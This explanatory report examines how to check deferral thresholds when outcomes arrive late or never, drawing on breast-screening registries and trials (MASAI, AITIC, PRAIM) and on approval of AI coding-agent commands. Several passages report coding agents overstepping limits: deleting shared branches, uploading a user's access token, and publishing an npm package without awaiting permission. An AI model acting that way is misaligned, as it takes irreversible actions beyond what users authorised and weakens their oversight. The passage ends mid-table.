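# Checking deferral decisions when outcomes arrive late or never: medical screening and AI oversight

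## What a deferral decision is and which of its errors can be seen

A deferral system settles some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. Breast-screening programmes use such systems to sort mammograms, the X-ray images that radiologists check for tumours. Software developers use them to decide which commands from an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, can run at once and which must wait for approval. Usually, a model gives every case a score and the operator picks a deferral threshold. Cases above the threshold go to a human, or to more humans than they otherwise would. For cases below it, called undeferred cases, the system's decision stands. Most cases are harmless, so this saves a lot of work, but the system's worst mistakes are among the undeferred cases, which nobody has reviewed.

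Suppose software gives a mammogram a low score, and the screening programme clears it on that basis and sends the woman a letter with a normal result. If the image contained a tumour, the programme finds out when she notices a lump or a later screen detects it, perhaps years afterwards. Confirming that there was no tumour can take even longer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, researchers at a Norwegian hospital accepted certain high-scoring examinations as free of cancer only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

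Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a case, adapted from the AI company's internal incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. If such a command runs without a prompt for approval, a colleague may complain the next morning. Or the colleague may find the branch gone two months later, redo the work and never connect the loss with the agent, since there is no registry that links the two.

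Breast screening programmes mostly do not clear an image without a human reading it. The standard practice in Europe is double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Some programmes add a consensus conference or an arbiter, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains in its account of Germany. Since November 2021, a commercial AI system in Denmark's Capital Region has chosen which mammograms get one reader and which get two, so deferral there means a second reader (RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*). NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a similar effort in Britain,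 a trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two.

Eye screening has gone further. IDx-DR, which checks the retina for diabetic damage, works in primary-care offices without a clinician interpreting the results. In its main trial, on 900 patients, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity). *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which reviews this and similar systems, says they gain throughput and access "at the cost of any continual feedback signal".

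### Two rows, one of them blank

A deferral decision can go right or wrong in two ways each, which makes four cells. A large Norwegian evaluation makes it possible to put numbers in them. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers screening from 2004 to 2021, under ordinary double reading. The researchers ran an AI system over the old images and looked at what lay in the 70% with the lowest scores. If a programme had cleared those and deferred the other 30%, the published counts give this table, with the harmless cells rounded:

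| | Bad case (cancer) | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | Reviewer has a chance to catch it: 7,057 | Needless review: about 298,100 |
| Undeferred | Nobody looks: 732 | Rightly left alone: about 711,300 |

The table gives a sensitivity of 90.6% (7,057 of 7,789 cancers passed on) and a specificity of about 70%. The other 732 cancers were missed, a false-negative rate of 9.4%. The missed-case rate divides the same 732 cancers by the number of undeferred cases, which gives about 1.03 per 1,000. Readers will probably view these misses differently depending on which rate they see.

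The table is complete only because radiologists had read every image and someone had recorded the later diagnoses. If a programme actually cleared the lower 70%, its reviewers would label the deferred row within days or weeks, but they would know only the total for the undeferred row, about 712,000 examinations, until outcomes appeared.

Even the deferred row gets imperfect labels. The Norwegian radiologists found 5,870 of its 7,057 cancers at screening; the other 1,187 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. A reviewer's verdict on an AI agent's action may be a less reliable label, because the reviewer may not have checked the action closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents, and 130 of 203 respondents said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review.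 The share was 61% among those who read the agent's code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Research on "learning to defer", the branch of machine learning that designs these systems, mostly assumes that the correct answer is known for every case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) accounts for human decisions existing only for deferred cases, but still assumes a test set with the correct answer for every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the field's theoretical guarantees also generally assume that labels and costs are either given or available on request.

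### What can be wrong with a label

An outcome label is the later fact that shows whether a decision was right. The label for the cleared mammogram is delayed. By the time it arrives, the decision has taken effect, and the programme may have moved to a new version of the software, in which case the label describes a system no longer in use.

Other labels exist only for some cases, because an earlier decision determined whether anyone would see the outcome. Statisticians call these selective labels. Delay and selection often occur together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns its deferral policy while running, from human feedback that arrives late and only on the cases it defers. Raising the threshold in such a system shrinks the next batch of data by removing the cases needed to tell whether raising it was a mistake.

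Some labels never arrive. Anthropic's incident log also contains an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub to an internal computing cluster. Somebody may have opened the file without leaving a trace, or nobody may have opened it, and waiting will not show which happened. A reviewer who looks at the command afterwards can tell that it was reckless, but not whether it did any damage.

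The last difficulty is that people may agree on what happened but disagree on whether it was bad. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a run in which an agent asks its user a question, does not wait for the answer, publishes a software package to the public library npm and reports that the new version is live. The publication is easy to verify, but whether it counts as a violation depends on what the user had authorised. The grading instructions have to specify that permission must come before the act or at that moment, and that a "go ahead" covers only what that turn covered. Two careful graders could still interpret a vague request differently.

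Medicine has this problem too, despite its reputation for hard endpoints. A cancer diagnosis does not settle whether the earlier reading of the woman's mammogram was an error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and classified them by consensus. They classed 8 as false negatives and 19 as true negatives, with no visible tumour. The remaining 19 showed minimal signs, which were significant in 10 cases and non-specific in 9. Between 17% and 59% of the cancers were therefore visible at screening, depending on how many of those with minimal signs are counted.

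### When review is worth its cost

Where should the threshold lie, if the operator did know the risks? Let p be the chance that a case is bad, C the harm a bad case does if it goes through, c the cost of one review, and s the chance that the reviewer catches a bad case. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C. Deferring it costs c for certain, plus the harm from bad cases that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − s) × C. Deferral is cheaper when

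p × C > c + p × (1 − s) × C,

which simplifies to

**p × s × C > c.**

The threshold is therefore p = c / (s × C). Measured in reviews, c = 1. If preventing one bad case is worth 2,000 reviews (C = 2,000) and reviewers catch 80% of bad cases (s = 0.8), the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 0.000625, or one in 1,600. The operator should defer a case that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because its one-in-1,000 chance of harm is above the threshold.

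The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do by raising false alarms. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes this harm and assumes that the reviewer is wrong with the same probability on bad and harmless cases. Even a harm as small as 3 per false alarm raises the threshold in the example above by 60%, from 0.000625 to 0.0010, because nearly all the cases near the threshold are harmless and each could cause a false alarm.

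Poor review is a reason to defer less, since most of the reviewers' work achieves nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts. Setting s = 0.136 in the rule raises the threshold to about 0.0037, or one in 272. The cost c also varies, since *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats human experts as a queue, in which the cost of one more deferral depends on how many cases are already waiting.

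The value of s also varies between cases. In the Norwegian data, radiologists found 83% of the cancers in the high-scoring 30% of examinations. In the low-scoring 70% they found 107 of 732, or 15%, presumably because many of those tumours were invisible or had not yet formed. With the invented costs above, reviewing an average low-scoring examination would be worthwhile if s were 0.8 (0.00103 × 0.8 × 2,000 is about 1.6, more than the cost of 1), but not at the observed 0.15 (about 0.3). Learning this required people to read all 712,000 images.

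### Why a low threshold needs so many labels

An operator can apply a threshold of 0.000625 correctly only if the model's scores are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the cases to which it assigns a 1% risk turn out bad. Many models rank cases well but are badly calibrated, and Yu and colleagues point out that this kind of rule will then send the wrong number of cases to review. If the model assigns a risk of 0.0005 to cases whose true risk is 0.001, the rule defers none of them, although it should defer them all.

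Only outcomes can expose such an error, and at these rates it takes many of them. Among 10,000 labelled cases exactly on the threshold, we would expect about six bad ones. Chance will put the count between two and eleven about 95% of the time, so the estimated risk could be as low as a third of the true value or nearly double it.

Yu and colleagues had this problem under much easier conditions. They predicted days on which the Columbia River is too warm for salmon, assigning a loss of 100 to a missed day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a day that the model calls safe should go to review if the chance of error exceeds 0.01, which is sixteen times the threshold in the example above. Gauges measured the water temperature independently, so every day in the dataset had a label. Even so, one block of 488 days contained too few errors to fit their risk estimator,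 and they had to pool 1,195 days, about 8% of them errors. The resulting estimator ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence did. But using it sent more days to review (44% against 31%) and produced a higher average loss per day (0.567 against 0.416) than an old rule that sends low-confidence predictions to a human. A deferral system for rare harms has to estimate smaller risks from fewer bad cases, and it needs labels for the low-scoring cases, which it does not defer.

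### Validating a threshold and correcting it

Checking a threshold can mean either validating it or correcting it. Validating it means asking whether it is good enough, for instance whether the missed-case rate stays under a set limit. Correcting it means asking which way it should move.

Some common methods do neither. Palomba and colleagues describe two ways of setting a threshold. An operator can search for the value that gives the best accuracy on labelled cases, or take a percentile of the scores so that a fixed share of cases goes to humans. The percentile method needs no labels, but it controls only the workload, not the number of missed cases.

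Validation is harder than correction because it requires knowing how much harm is in the whole undeferred row, including bad cases with very low scores. Correction can start with the deferred cases near the threshold. The number of bad cases that reviewers find per review equals p × s, so the operator does not need to know p and s separately. With C = 2,000 and c = 1, review breaks even at one find per 2,000 cases. If the cases just above the threshold yield one find in 10,000, the system is deferring too much. If they yield one in 200, the cases just below it are probably worth reviewing too, as long as risk does not jump at the threshold. One of Palomba and colleagues' methods relies on a similar continuity assumption, and its estimate holds only at the threshold.

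That is useful but limited, because it shows which way to move the threshold but not how far. It also depends on a value for C, which reviews do not supply, since a dangerous command that a reviewer stops causes no harm to measure. And if the score misses some kind of harm, the cases involving it will score far below the threshold, among the routine ones, and reviewing cases near the threshold will not find them.

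A threshold that passes validation can still need correcting later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, but the data had shifted when the system ran at 12 live sites, and the threshold needed recalibration.

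## How cancer registries reveal what screening missed

Screening programmes can follow women for years after a cleared mammogram because many countries keep a cancer registry, a database of all cancers diagnosed in the population. By matching its records against the registry, a programme can count the women it cleared who were later diagnosed with cancer. The count covers all undeferred cases, including those with the lowest scores. However, it arrives late, and radiologists must then review the old images to learn which cancers anyone could have caught.

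### From a normal result to a statistic

Suppose a woman in Norway attends screening in 2022 and both radiologists overlook a tumour. They usually finish reading within about a week, and the Cancer Registry, which runs the programme, sends her a letter with a normal result. In 2023 she finds a lump, and a hospital diagnoses cancer from a biopsy. Norwegian law has required doctors to report cancers since 1952. Clinicians, pathologists and hospitals report to the registry separately, and it learns of only 0.2% of cancers from a death certificate alone, according to *Breast cancer mortality among women who have attended BreastScreen Norway, 1996–2023*. Everyone in the country has an 11-digit personal number, which lets registry staff link the diagnosis to her earlier screen. Norway invites women every two years, so a cancer diagnosed within 24 months of a negative screen, as hers was, counts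 as an interval cancer.

The registry cannot calculate a final interval cancer rate for a period until every woman screened in it has been followed for 24 months. *Kvalitetsstatus i Mammografiprogrammet* (Holen, Hofvind and colleagues, 2026), a quality report on the Norwegian programme published in July 2026, gives the rate for 2022 and 2023 as 2.0 per 1,000 women. This is between the programme's desirable level of 1.8 and its acceptable level of 2.3. The last of these women had completed her follow-up only about seven months before publication, so most of the delay was unavoidable. Figures that do not depend on follow-up are published much sooner. *Key figures and reports in BreastScreen Norway*, a web page from the national public health institute (FHI), already gives the share of women called back in 2025 (2.9%) and the cancers found at screening (6.2 per 1,000), but its tables do not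 include interval cancers.

Ireland took longer. Its health service, the HSE, runs the screening programme, but a separate body keeps the cancer registry, so the two had to agree a protocol for sharing personal data lawfully. The HSE then sent the registry the details of women screened in 2017 and 2018. Registry staff identified those who developed breast cancer within 24 months of a clear screen, the HSE calculated the rates, and the registry checked them. The rate was 11 to 12 interval cancers per 10,000 women, within the target of fewer than 12.5. HSE's *Measuring our rate of interval breast cancers* (2025) appeared in June, about four and a half years after the last of these women completed her follow-up.

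England screens women for breast cancer every three years. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that 992 of every 1,000 women screened get a normal result, and that around three of those 992 develop breast cancer before their next appointment. These are called interval cancers, and the same source puts them at about 6,000 women a year. According to *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, the programme's quality assurance service usually notifies the local screening service of such a cancer through a national database called SHIM, and the local service then requests the images from the time of diagnosis. The official guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening*, sets deadlines of four and six months for steps in this work.

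Matching screening records to cancer registries is difficult. Brettschneider, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Development and quality appraisal of a new English breast screening linked data*, tried to link thirty years of English screening records with the cancer registry. Software problems prevented them from extracting data at 3 of the 79 screening centres. Not all women had an NHS number before 1997, so many of the earlier outcomes are missing. Even after 1997, the number identified the woman but not the screen that had led to a diagnosis, so the researchers had to match records by date. If a screening record showed a cancer, they linked it to a registry diagnosis made between 7 days before the screen and 100 days after it. They classed the remaining 559,443 cancers in the registry as not screen-detected. If a woman's tests after a suspicious mammogram took four months, her cancer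 could be wrongly classed as not screen-detected.

### What the old images show

An interval cancer may have been plainly visible on the screening mammogram, hidden in dense tissue, too faint for a sensible reader to act on, or not yet present. Radiologists review the old images to find out which.

In England, reviewers compare the screening images with those taken at diagnosis. If there are no diagnostic mammograms, they record the cancer as unclassifiable and end the review, according to a government flowchart also titled *Breast screening*. Otherwise they grade the original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. The English guidance gives the split as about 80%, 13% and 7%. An unsatisfactory grade triggers the duty of candour, a legal obligation to tell the patient that something went wrong with her care. This could make reviewers reluctant to give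 that grade, but the figures alone cannot show whether it does.

Norwegian breast centres send their review results to the Cancer Registry at least once a year. For 2024, 15 of the 16 centres did so, and Holen and colleagues report that radiologists judged 8.0% of the reviewed interval cancers to have been overlooked. The procedures are still developing. According to Helsedirektoratet's *Styringsgruppe for nasjonale kreftscreeningprogram* (2024), a working group asked for guidelines on how to classify the findings, and on when and how to inform a woman whose earlier images show something suspicious. Ireland reviews individual cases at the patient's request, and in HSE's *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020* (2020), an expert group advised against reviewing all past cases.

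Research reviews have found larger shares. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, studied a Swiss programme that screened 151,233 women between 2010 and 2019. Three radiologists examined the old images without knowing where the tumours had later appeared, with 90 normal mammograms mixed in so that they would not expect a cancer every time. Of the 119 interval cancers with complete results, the study classes 37 (31.1%) as potentially missed, because the radiologists would have sent those women for further tests, and the other 82 (68.9%) as showing no abnormality in retrospect.

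Both numbers are less certain than they look. At least one of the three radiologists had rated 42 of the 82 "no abnormality" cancers high enough to call for a group discussion, so the label does not mean that nobody saw anything. The 31.1% could also be too high, because the reviewers had no diagnostic mammograms and could not check whether the spot that worried them was where the tumour later appeared.

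*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review of 46 interval cancers, used the opposite method. (Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that reduces tissue overlap in the images.) Moshina and colleagues gave their radiologists the diagnostic images and the location of each biopsy-confirmed tumour. Someone who knows where to look will find more, but the reviewers reserved "false negative" for obvious findings at the cancer site. Only 17% of the cancers met that standard. Earlier reviews of conventional mammograms had found that 4% to 40% were missed through reader error, depending partly on the method.

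The choice of method can decide whether more human review looks worthwhile. In the cost rule p × s × C > c, the interval-cancer rate gives a rough value for p among women with a normal result, and the share of overlooked cancers does the same for s, the chance that another reader would have caught them. Norway had 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and this example uses an invented value of 2,000 reviews for each one prevented. If 8% were catchable, one more reading of each cleared mammogram would be worth 0.002 × 0.08 × 2,000 = 0.32 reviews, less than the one review it takes. With the Swiss share of 31.1% and the other values unchanged, it would be worth 1.24 reviews, enough to justify the extra reading.

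A failure to defer also does not explain every interval cancer. In the Swiss programme, 15 of the 37 potentially missed cancers were in women whom doctors had already called back for further tests, including some biopsies, without finding the tumour. A lower deferral threshold would not have helped these women, because a human had already examined their cases.

There is also little evidence that software can find the tumours that radiologists cannot see. Subelack and colleagues ran an AI system on the same images, and it gave a score of 50 or more to 13.4% of the cancers without visible abnormalities. According to the manufacturer's reference figures, the same percentage of women without breast cancer score that high, so at that cut-off the system did no better on these cancers than random flagging would have. Subelack and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the software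 adds something to what radiologists see. In the Norwegian review, a different AI system marked the right place in only one of the 19 true negatives.

### How the follow-up window changes the answer

Interval cancers accumulate slowly. For women screened in England in 2004–05, NHSBSP's *National collation of breast interval cancer data* (2012) gives 0.46 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 in the first year after the screen, 1.01 in the second and 1.19 in the third. A programme that stopped counting after one year would have found 17% of the three-year total, or 55% if it stopped after two. England's rate of about 3 per 1,000 cannot be compared directly with Norway's 2.0 because it covers a longer period. The two-year English figure for 2004–05 was about 1.5, but it excludes non-invasive cancers, which Norway includes.

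A longer window also includes more tumours that the screen could not have found. In the tomosynthesis review, Moshina and colleagues report that 17 of the 19 tumours classed as true negatives were diagnosed more than a year after the screen.

The evaluation of Google's mammography system on British data, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, shows how much depends on this choice. Kelly and colleagues chose 39 months of follow-up to cover the three-year screening interval plus some allowance for late appointments. They counted interval cancers and also next-round cancers, which the programme found at the woman's following routine visit. Their headline sensitivity for the AI is 54.1%. To allow comparison with studies that have shorter follow-up, they also give the figure for screen-detected cancers alone, which is 91.3%. Their counts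 make it possible to work out a value in between, and to estimate the missed-case rate if the AI had been the only reader:

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by the AI | AI sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 examinations the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% | 0.7 |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% | 3.0 |
| Also next-round cancers | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% | 8.5 |

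Every row uses the same software, images and threshold. In the first row, a cancer counts only if the human readers found it at the time, so their sensitivity is 100% by definition and the AI can at most match it. The second and third rows add 1,125 cancers that the programme did not find at that screen, and the AI flagged about a quarter of them. The wider window lowers the AI's measured sensitivity but puts it above that of the first human reader, which was 43.7% over the full 39 months.

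None of the three figures is the true sensitivity. The 91.3% leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, and the 54.1% counts as misses some tumours that may not have existed when the woman had her mammogram. Some of the AI's detections were also due to chance. It marked the exact lesion in 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged, and in the others it marked something else in a woman who later developed cancer. If the two services that recorded lesion positions are typical, counting only correct marks would cut the share of interval cancers it found from 25% to about 15%.

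Whether an operator keeps a promise to hold missed cases below, say, 4 per 1,000 would therefore depend on the follow-up window. The Norwegian evaluation of a million examinations gave a false-negative rate of 9.4% for clearing the lowest-scoring 70%. It included interval cancers but not those found at the next screening round, and the rate would very likely be higher if it had included both.

### Women whom follow-up does not reach

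The 336 interval cancers in the British study are an adjusted total rather than a count from a fixed group of women. Kelly and colleagues found that local services' records of interval cancers can be incomplete, so they added known interval cancers at random, some from as early as 2011, until each service reached its rate in the national SHIM database. Where the database had no rate, they assumed 3.0 per 1,000. This corrects the number of cancers but perhaps not the mix. For example, if services tend to lose track of women who are diagnosed at a distant hospital, adding more of the cancers they did record will still leave those women underrepresented.

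Women who never return are another problem, because a tumour can cause no symptoms for years. The researchers therefore wanted a later negative screen before they counted a woman as healthy. They replaced most of the women who had not returned with others of similar age who had, exempting only the oldest, who were leaving the programme anyway. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly. A check would be especially useful for these women, but the remaining data provide little evidence about them. In one of the ten deprivation groups, the AI's sensitivity could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than the first reader's to 24 points higher.

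Norway's cancer registry follows every screened woman for breast cancer, whether or not she returns to the programme or moves to another county, according to *Number of prior negative screening outcomes does not influence future risk*. It can therefore count later cancers, but only once they are diagnosed. A woman who stops attending and has a tumour without symptoms still counts as healthy until symptoms appear, and attendance in 2024–2025 was 78.4%. Mammograms outside the programme cause a smaller distortion. If a private clinic finds a tumour between two screening rounds, it counts as an interval cancer even though it had caused no symptoms. Holen and colleagues note that nobody has a systematic overview of how common this screening is.

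### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Despite these gaps, a missed cancer that grows will usually end up in a registry. Overdiagnosis, the opposite error, leaves no such record. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* defines it as detecting breast cancers that would not have become clinically apparent in the woman's lifetime without screening. Some tumours grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else first, and others may not grow at all. She gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery and radiotherapy because of it.

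This label never becomes available for an individual woman, however long we wait. Doctors treat the cancers they find, so nobody can observe what a tumour would have done if left alone. If the woman is healthy twenty years later, the treatment may have saved her or she may never have been in danger. A biopsy shows that the cells are cancerous but cannot show how they would have developed.

This reverses the usual assumption that reviewed cases have the better labels. Reviewers had examined every case in the deferred row of the previous section's table, but some of its "bad cases" were harmless, and nobody knows which. Most interval cancers, by contrast, have caused symptoms. It is less certain that next-round cancers would have done so, because screening found them too. Some of the AI's apparent misses in the British study may therefore have been tumours that were better left undiscovered.

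Overdiagnosis also distorts sensitivity, which the Norwegian programme calculates by dividing screen-detected cancers by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers. With 63 screen-detected and 20 interval cancers per 10,000 women, sensitivity is 75.9%. Suppose that new software leads radiologists to find 10 more cancers per 10,000 women, all of them harmless. Sensitivity rises to 73 / 93, or 78.5%, but ten more women have treatment they did not need. The interval-cancer rate is the better guide here because it stays at 20, whereas it should have fallen if the additional cancers had been dangerous and about to cause symptoms.

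Tumour type gives some indication of whether a cancer would have caused harm. In a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader, Kelly and colleagues found 231 cancers that ordinary double reading had missed. They classed 215 (93%) as higher risk, a category that includes all invasive cancers and high-grade cancers that are not yet invasive. The extra cancers are therefore less likely to be mostly harmless, but some could still be overdiagnosed, because an invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm in a woman's lifetime.

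Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis for whole populations. If screening only brought diagnoses forward, the additional cancers found among women of screening age should be followed by a similar drop after they leave the programme. An excess that never disappears suggests overdiagnosis. In Norway, screening began in four counties in 1995 and 1996 and reached the others between 1999 and 2005, so researchers can compare invited and uninvited women of the same age over the same period. *Non-progressive breast carcinomas detected at mammography screening* uses registry data for women aged 49 to 84, grouped by birth cohort, calendar year and county. *Overdiagnosis among women attending a population-based mammography screening program* uses individual records, with dates of death and emigration. Both methods can estimate what share of cancers were harmless, but neither can identify which ones.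 The estimate also depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without screening.

No registry can supply the true figure for overdiagnosis, but people who have to decide whether a screening programme does more good than harm can test how much that figure matters. *Quality adjusted life years in the presence and absence* models 100,000 Norwegian women invited to screening every two years from age 50 to 69 and follows them to age 85. It calculates the net gain in quality-adjusted life years under several assumptions about overdiagnosis.

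## What trials show about mammograms cleared by AI

Cancer registry data can show how many interval cancers follow a screening policy, but not how many of them a different policy would have prevented. Estimating that requires a comparison of AI-supported and ordinary reading, which researchers have made in a randomised trial in Sweden (MASAI), a paired trial in Spain (AITIC) and an observational study in Germany (PRAIM). The Norwegian evaluation described earlier adds evidence from old examinations. In all four studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest AI scores. The results therefore give fairly good estimates of how many cancers human readers find among the low-scoring mammograms, but only indirect evidence of what would happen if nobody read them.

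### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and 105,915 remained in the analysis. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Just after each woman's mammogram, software in the image archive randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, so a radiologist read every mammogram and deferral added a second reader.

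The AI group differed from the control group in other ways too. Its radiologists saw the risk score of every examination and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they used a lot of discretion. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows that they recalled 189 of the 490 women in this category, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

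The main outcome was the interval-cancer rate, so the result was not published until January 2026, three years after the last woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts only as descriptive.

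### What "no worse" means

MASAI was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Researchers instead use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they set a margin, which is how much worse a result they would tolerate. Afterward, they calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data. The new method passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

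The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20 between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading stayed within the margin because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20.

The trial passed narrowly. The usual approximation for a ratio of two rates reproduces the published interval. By the same formula, the upper limit would have been 1.21 if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82. With 93 in each group, the limit would have been 1.33 and the trial would have failed, even though the two methods had done equally well. If there is no real difference, a trial needs about 470 interval cancers in each group for an 80% chance of passing. At the Swedish rate, that means more than half a million women. Lång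 and colleagues had calculated that 100,000 would be enough, presumably because they expected more interval cancers or a benefit from AI.

The result does not establish a reduction in interval cancers either. ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

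Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be, so Lång and colleagues chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against workload. The results make it possible to estimate the trade-off this implies. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women. A 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant 0.35 more per 1,000 women. A programme only just willing to accept this trade-off values one interval cancer at about 2,600 readings, close to the invented figure of 2,000 in the earlier examples.

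Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise came from radiologists finding more cancers at screening, 338 in the AI group against 262 in the control group. If the interval-cancer rate had been the same in both groups, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, against 45 in the control group. But it also had more invasive cancers (270 against 217), and about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, so overdiagnosis probably explains only part of the increase. After allowing for the 11 fewer interval cancers, about 64 additional cancers remain. Ordinary reading might have found some of them at the next screening round, in which case the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group in that round.

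### Why the trial does not validate the threshold

MASAI compared two complete reading policies, and a policy can do well overall even if its threshold is badly placed. For example, dropping the second reader at scores of 8 and 9 might miss some cancers, while the marks on the images help radiologists find a larger number. The programme would find more cancers in total, but it would do better still if it kept the second reader at those scores. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because the AI group had no second readers at those scores. The control group had second readers, but nobody ran the software on its images during the trial.

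Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that the researchers are now running the same AI system on the control images to compare low-risk and high-risk examinations. They could then count the interval cancers at each score after one reading and after two, although the numbers will be small. They also planned to keep the images to test later versions of the software against the known outcomes. Those tests will show which cancers a new version scores low, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

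The trial gives even less support for leaving images unread, because every image had a reader, but it does show how many cancers that reader found. In the interim analysis, single radiologists found 30 cancers among 6,351 examinations with scores of 8 or 9, or one per 212 readings. They found six among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or one per 5,077. If preventing one bad case is worth the effort of 2,000 readings, the benefit of a reading is about nine times the effort it takes in the first group and about 0.4 times in the second.

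### Cancers among images the software would clear

The AITIC trial tested what would happen if nobody read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7 (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*). It applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, the same version of Transpara as in MASAI cleared scores of 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the other examinations with AI support. The trial was paired, meaning that each woman served as her own comparison. Because the standard readers saw every image, no examination actually went unread.

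The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard strategy. It also recalled more women, 5.5% instead of 4.8%. The trial's designers were willing to accept a relative increase in recalls of up to 5%, but the entire confidence interval for the actual increase, 9.0% to 20.6%, was above that limit.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast*, a summary on an oncology news site, reports that the standard strategy found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the AI strategy found 54 that the standard strategy missed. Eleven of the 24 were in the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared. In the other 13 cases, radiologists with AI support had read the images and not recalled the woman. The net gain of 30 cancers therefore combines a loss of 11 from clearing images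 with a gain of 41 from AI-supported reading of the rest. A programme could avoid the loss and keep the gain if human readers still read the low-scoring images, but it would give up the saving in work.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a larger study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, made by Vara, tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that warned radiologists when they judged a highly suspicious image to be normal and prompted them to look again. Two radiologists still read every examination, and they found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged normal.

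The next table shows these results alongside the Norwegian ones. For AITIC, the number of cleared examinations is an estimate based on the share of readings saved with each type of image.

| Study | Examinations that the software scored low | Cancers that radiologists found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lowest 70% | about 712,000 | 107 | 0.15 |
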